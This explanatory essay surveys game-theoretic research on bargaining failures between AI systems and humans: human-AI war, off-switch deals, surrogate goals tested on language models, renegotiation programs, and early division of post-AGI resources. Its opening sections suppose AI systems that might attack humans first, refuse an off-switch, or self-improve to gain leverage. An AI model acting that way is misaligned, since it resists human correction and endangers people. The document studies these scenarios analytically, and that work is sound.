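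Human states can learn about each other's strength from past wars and from what they spend on weapons, but humans and AI systems have never fought a war. Goldstein notes that a system's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to how it would fight, that engineers can't fully explain how AI systems reach their decisions, and that some weapons might be useless against a machine. Both sides would find it hard to forecast the outcome of a war, and they might analyse the same data so differently that sharing it wouldn't bring their estimates closer together. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident because they can't imagine AI as anything but an obedient tool.

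Growing AI capabilities could cause a war even if both sides agreed on the odds of winning. Humans might attack while they could still win, or the AI systems might strike first because they expected this. Developers could make AI more powerful with more data and computing power, and AI systems might improve themselves. A sudden jump in ability would be more dangerous than a gradual one. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, who argues that rational parties may still be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually.

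Some possible compromises would shift power. If humans let AI systems improve themselves a little, the systems would be in a somewhat better position to demand more later. If the AI systems accepted an off-switch, they would have to trust humans not to use it whenever a new dispute arose. Goldstein proposes a limit on the growth of AI capabilities, but AI systems with enough power to bargain might demand a lot in return for accepting one. These are mostly problems of enforcement rather than disputes over how to divide the gains.

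Goldstein's third concern is how far a war would spread once it began. He models this as a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. The payoffs are shares of the resources at stake, with the humans' share listed first.

| | AI systems limit the war | AI systems wage total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans limit the war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Humans wage total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

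Both sides do best if both show restraint. But if humans think the AI systems will limit the war with probability q, restraint is worth 0.4q to them and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Restraint is therefore better for humans only if q is above one half, and the AI systems likewise need to think humans are more likely than not to show restraint.

In human wars, focal points can provide this confidence. Armies may stop at a river or a coastline, refrain from using gas or nuclear weapons, or spare civilians so that the enemy will spare theirs. Most of these limits work because both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems might have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, and their data centres might be in the middle of human cities. Humans would then have little to offer in return for the safety of their own population.

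The same lack of symmetry could make it harder to divide the gains from peace. Two people dividing a dollar can fall back on an even split. An even split between humans and AI systems could mean equal shares for the two groups or for every individual, but an AI system that can copy itself could become as many individuals as it liked.

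## Proposals for limiting the loss

Two sides that might not reach an agreement can still arrange beforehand to make failure less damaging. Armies, for example, have sometimes let one champion from each side fight in place of everyone else. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, lists this as a possible precedent for the method it favours. Other proposals are to settle each side's share of the gains before anyone knows who will be strong, or to have developers agree on terms before their AI systems meet.

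### Making a clash less destructive

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off than they would have been without it, whatever they believe about how the others will play.

Suppose two sides make incompatible demands 10% of the time, and each loses 100 when they do. Each then loses 10 on average. If they arrange beforehand to lose only 10 each in a clash, the average loss falls to 1 and both gain 9. They don't have to agree on what a fair share is. This assumes that they clash no more often than before.

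Making a clash less harmful can leave both sides worse off, because they have less to fear from demanding more. In the earlier game, Ann and Bob each ask for sixty cents or forty. Suppose that if both ask for sixty, they also get into a fight that costs each of them a dollar. In the symmetric equilibrium, each asks for sixty about 7% of the time and expects 49.3 cents. If the fight costs only ten cents, each asks for sixty about 17% of the time and expects 48.3 cents. If they had still asked for sixty only about 7% of the time, each would have gained 0.4 cents from the cheaper fight.

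A safe Pareto improvement therefore has to reduce the damage from a clash without changing what anyone demands. For example, both sides could commit to bargain exactly as they would have otherwise, and to abide by the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. The commitment must be binding because the loser of a simulated war, like the loser of Dai's die roll, still has its army.

Another way is to improve every outcome in proportion. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows this with a version of Chicken. Two drivers can each dare or swerve. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and herself nothing. She would never choose this on her own, because swerving always gives her more. But 8 is more than their combined payoff in any other outcome, so the drivers can use this option to create extra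 value and divide it. Instead of playing directly, they write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and commit to act on the combination. The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| | Original game | With slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

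If the first driver's slip is marked "dare" and the second's is marked "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first pays her 3. If both slips are marked "dare", a lottery decides the outcome. They crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2.

Swerving is now better by 5 instead of 10 against an opponent who dares, and daring is now better by 1 instead of 2 against one who swerves. Both differences have halved, so neither driver has a new reason to dare, and each should choose as before. Both drivers are at least as well off as before under every combination of choices.

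A coin toss can't guarantee this. If each driver expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 from the original game. A fair toss to decide who swerves would give each an average of only 3, so both would refuse it. They can accept the slips, however, without agreeing on who would have swerved.

Bargainers may still disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched for these improvements in hundreds of thousands of randomly generated games. When players could commit to pay each other, improvements existed more often and brought larger gains. But payments also tended to make choosing among improvements a harder bargaining problem, because any extra gain could go to either player.

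### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal protects someone from threats by giving their AI agent something harmless to care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave a local market. She tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves. If Bob has made his agent care just as much about stopping Alice from burning $100, she can threaten to burn the money instead. The new threat costs her no more to carry out and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

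Bob could also order his agent never to give in to any threat, but that would take away Alice's chance of getting what she wants. A surrogate goal leaves her chances unchanged, so she has less reason to resist it. For it to work, she has to believe that the agent cares about burnt money. If the agent cares equally about both threats, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate.

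Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 invented scenarios to test whether language models could follow such a goal. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread rumours about him or to burn its own money. The researchers put each scenario to a model twenty times and compared how often the model gave in to each threat.

Instructing the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three prompts, in which the model first detected a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the ordinary threat it replaced, and finally answered the rewritten version. Because the last prompt didn't mention the surrogate goal, the model couldn't refuse on the grounds that burning money was harmless. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's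 other behaviour.

The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. The tests also had no Alice deciding whether to trust the agent, though the scheme depends on her trust.

The order in which Bob makes his decisions may also matter. If he sets his agent's demands himself, knowing that threats will no longer hurt him, he has little reason to keep the demands modest. An agent that is given its surrogate goal first and then chooses its own demands still has a reason for restraint, because it fears threats against that goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore worries that surrogate goals may work only if they are adopted before any other bargaining commitment.

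### Renegotiation between transparent agents

Even if everyone would gain from a safe Pareto improvement, each agent might do better by staying out and demanding more from those who take part. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) looked for conditions under which each agent would choose to join. Their agents commit to programs that can read one another. A renegotiation program follows its owner's original plan, but if that plan leads to a clash with another renegotiation program, it proposes an outcome that is better for both agents.

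The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two agents negotiating over whose values a powerful successor will have. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both make the same demands and still clash, but they then fall back on a struggle for control without the device.

The agents could also disagree about the fallback. To address this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program submit a set of fallbacks it would accept, and this set can depend on how the other program chooses its own. The programs then pick an efficient outcome from those in both sets.

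Under the paper's assumptions, no agent does worse than in the efficient outcome it likes least. Suppose two states are dividing territory worth 100. Each state's worst efficient outcome is to get none of it, for a payoff of 0, while war would leave each at −50. If both demand everything, they would normally fight, but with renegotiation neither ends up below 0. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the paper, points out that two nuclear powers would avoid a war that annihilates both if each would rather yield to any demand than fight it.

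The guarantee is useful for preventing clashes that are worse than surrender, but it doesn't secure any of the 100 that the parties could have shared. It also doesn't help Bostrom's two people, because losing the dollar leaves a person no worse off than conceding all of it.

A more generous fallback could encourage greed. If a failed negotiation led to an even split of the territory, each state could demand everything and still expect to get half. A fallback no better than complete surrender doesn't reward a state for holding out.

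The proof assumes that agents commit independently of each other, that each can be certain what the other has committed to, and that they know each other's payoffs. It also assumes that an agent doesn't expect others to bargain harder against it because it is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue, roughly, that bargaining harder would defeat its own purpose, because the agent would withhold the fallback from anyone who did so.

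The Center on Long-Term Risk questions this in its research agenda, because an agent might look only at whether others use safe Pareto improvements at all, and press harder against those that do. One of the paper's algorithms also offers its fallback too freely, which leaves it open to exploitation and needs fixing. The Center leaves open whether the result holds when one agent can commit first and influence the other. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds in that case, but the group has not fully checked it.

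Another open question is what it means to leave demands unchanged. Suppose an agent asks for 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have asked for only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent would stay out. Its demand doesn't depend on what the opponent does, but the agent still asks for more because it hopes for a milder clash. Researchers disagree about whether an opponent should object to this. It would also be hard to check for, because the opponent would need to know what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

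Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. A company might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval, a sensible precaution against losing control of it. But if a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a narrow exception for such cases.

### Settling shares early

None of these methods resolves the dispute over shares. Another approach is to settle it while neither side knows which will be stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China divide future resources before advanced AI lets one of them take nearly everything.

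Suppose each side has an even chance of getting everything or nothing. If a side's utility is the square root of its share, so that each extra unit matters less than the last, the gamble is worth 0.50 on average, while a guaranteed half is worth 0.71. A guaranteed quarter is also worth 0.50, so either side should accept any guaranteed share above 25%.

If one side is the favourite, it needs a larger share before it will sign, and less remains to divide:

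| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite needs | Other side needs | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 1.98% |

Waiting reduces the amount left to divide, even if the weaker side might catch up. Suppose the favourite's chance of winning is 70% today and equally likely to be 50% or 90% next year. The amount left would then fall from 42% today to an average of 34% next year. In Forethought's main example, the powers are more averse to risk, and at even odds each would accept as little as 1% of the total.

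Forethought recognises that the favourite may have reason to hold out, but expects the weaker side to offer it enough to settle early, citing the Coase theorem in support. This assumes away the problem Bostrom raised. At even odds, both sides would prefer any split between 25% and 75% to no deal, so they could still fight over half of the total. Settling early does help in one way, because an even split is an obvious focal point when the two sides are equally strong. Once the favourite has a 90% chance of winning, it would reject an even split, and both sides would accept any deal giving it between 81% and 99%, a range with no obvious focal point.

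The gains from a deal also depend on how likely each side thinks it is to win. If both believe they have a 70% chance, each needs at least 49% of the resources, and an even split still works. If both believe they have an 80% chance, each needs at least 64%, and no split can satisfy both. If a side values resources in proportion to its share, a guaranteed half is worth no more to it than an even chance of winning everything, so it gains from a deal only by avoiding the waste of a contest.

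Keeping the deal could be harder than signing it. A side that becomes confident it can take everything has a strong reason to break its promise, and fear of sanctions or a bad reputation won't stop it. Forethought considers several remedies. The two sides could grow at the same pace so that neither gains a decisive lead, build AI systems that punish any breach, or create a joint military force to enforce the terms. Forethought is fairly unsure that any of these would work, though more hopeful than not.

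If enforcement did work, it would also hold the parties to a bad deal. Leaders might sign before they understood what future resources were worth or what they would want them for. Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

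One safeguard is to cap the share of future resources that anyone can sign away, perhaps at 10%. The parties could also agree to cancel the deal if a future AI model judged that it had been unwise given the evidence available when they made it. Or they could make a deal that covers only the next twenty years and then negotiate again, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years. But two powers that expect a new negotiation may spend those years racing for the stronger position, and a deal that is easier to revise gives less protection to the side that falls behind.

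### Agreement between developers

Not knowing who will benefit might also help the companies or governments that build AI systems to agree. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that developers may find it easier to agree on bargaining rules than their systems would later.

Suppose two developers can each train their system to follow one of two rules for dividing resources. The first rule gives one system 60 and the other 40, and the second reverses these shares. If the systems follow different rules, both get nothing. Systems that know which rule favours them may each insist on that rule. Developers who can't tell which rule will favour their system expect 50 from either, so they care only about choosing the same one.

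Torges adds that people tend to worry more about avoiding a catastrophe than about gaining slightly more than a rival. Negotiators who don't know the best terms they could get also have reason to explore possible deals instead of holding firm to one position, although they may miss some gains.

Leaving the problem to more intelligent systems may not solve it. Two systems with different ideas of fairness would need a rule for choosing between those ideas, and any such rule would favour one side. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Training might also have fixed the systems' ideas of fairness too firmly for them to compromise.

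He expects the risk to be greatest when developers work separately. As an analogy, he cites research on the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 25% to 57% of the money, compared with the usual 42% to 48% among Western students. People who grow up with different norms may bring different expectations to a negotiation.

Developers could keep separate systems and make them compatible, for example by training them against each other or giving them common guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. Once both had adopted the same guidelines, neither would gain by abandoning them, so the agreement would need little policing. The developers could instead build one joint system. This would prevent bargaining between their AIs and end their race, but they would have to run a shared organisation and agree on whose goals the system should serve.

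Torges thinks a joint system would probably be better for the world, but he tentatively expects most developers to choose compatibility because it is cheaper. Governments have built joint projects such as the particle physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station, mainly to pool money or expertise. He knows of no case where rivals merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem.

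Neither option is certain to succeed. If two developers are in a close race, each may settle on a rule before seeing the other's choice. If they release new versions every few months, each may keep its own rule, hoping the other will adapt, which leads to another war of attrition. A developer that is clearly behind should adapt to the leader's rule, but a leader that far ahead may have little need to bargain. Governments could require every new system to pass tests against existing ones, which would push later developers towards compatible rules. Torges warns that this could also reward whoever releases a system first.

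Developers may also know more about their prospects than his argument allows. A company that expects to have the strongest system can guess that it will do better under a rule that rewards strength.

### A jointly owned machine

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies how a joint system should treat owners who disagree about facts as well as goals. The merged system described earlier gives each owner's goals a fixed weight. Critch proves that if the owners hold different beliefs, both may expect less from fixed weights than from another arrangement.

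In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will decide who gets a cake. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them, and a whole one is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, while Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27 (0.9 × 30).

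The robot can achieve this by shifting its priorities towards whichever owner predicts better. After each observation, it multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner had given to that observation. If both start with equal weights and the tint is red, the ratio becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) : (0.5 × 0.1) = 9 : 1

Alice's wishes now count nine times as much as Bob's, so she gets the whole cake. Critch proves that an arrangement must shift priorities in this way if no alternative would be better for both owners.

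Differences of opinion that would otherwise prevent a deal can make one more attractive. Two governments that each trust their own forecasts might both accept equal weights at the start, because each would expect its influence to grow.

But they can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, Alice and Bob will each get an average of 15, less than if they had shared the cake. The owner who turns out to be wrong also has a reason to break the agreement, which would be a serious danger if the machine controlled an army instead of a cake.

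Critch acknowledges other gaps. He assumes that each owner knows what the other believes, and doesn't explain how they would find out. His condition also allows arrangements that give an owner less than it would have had alone, including one that ignores that owner completely. The owners still have to negotiate the starting weights, just as they would with fixed ones.
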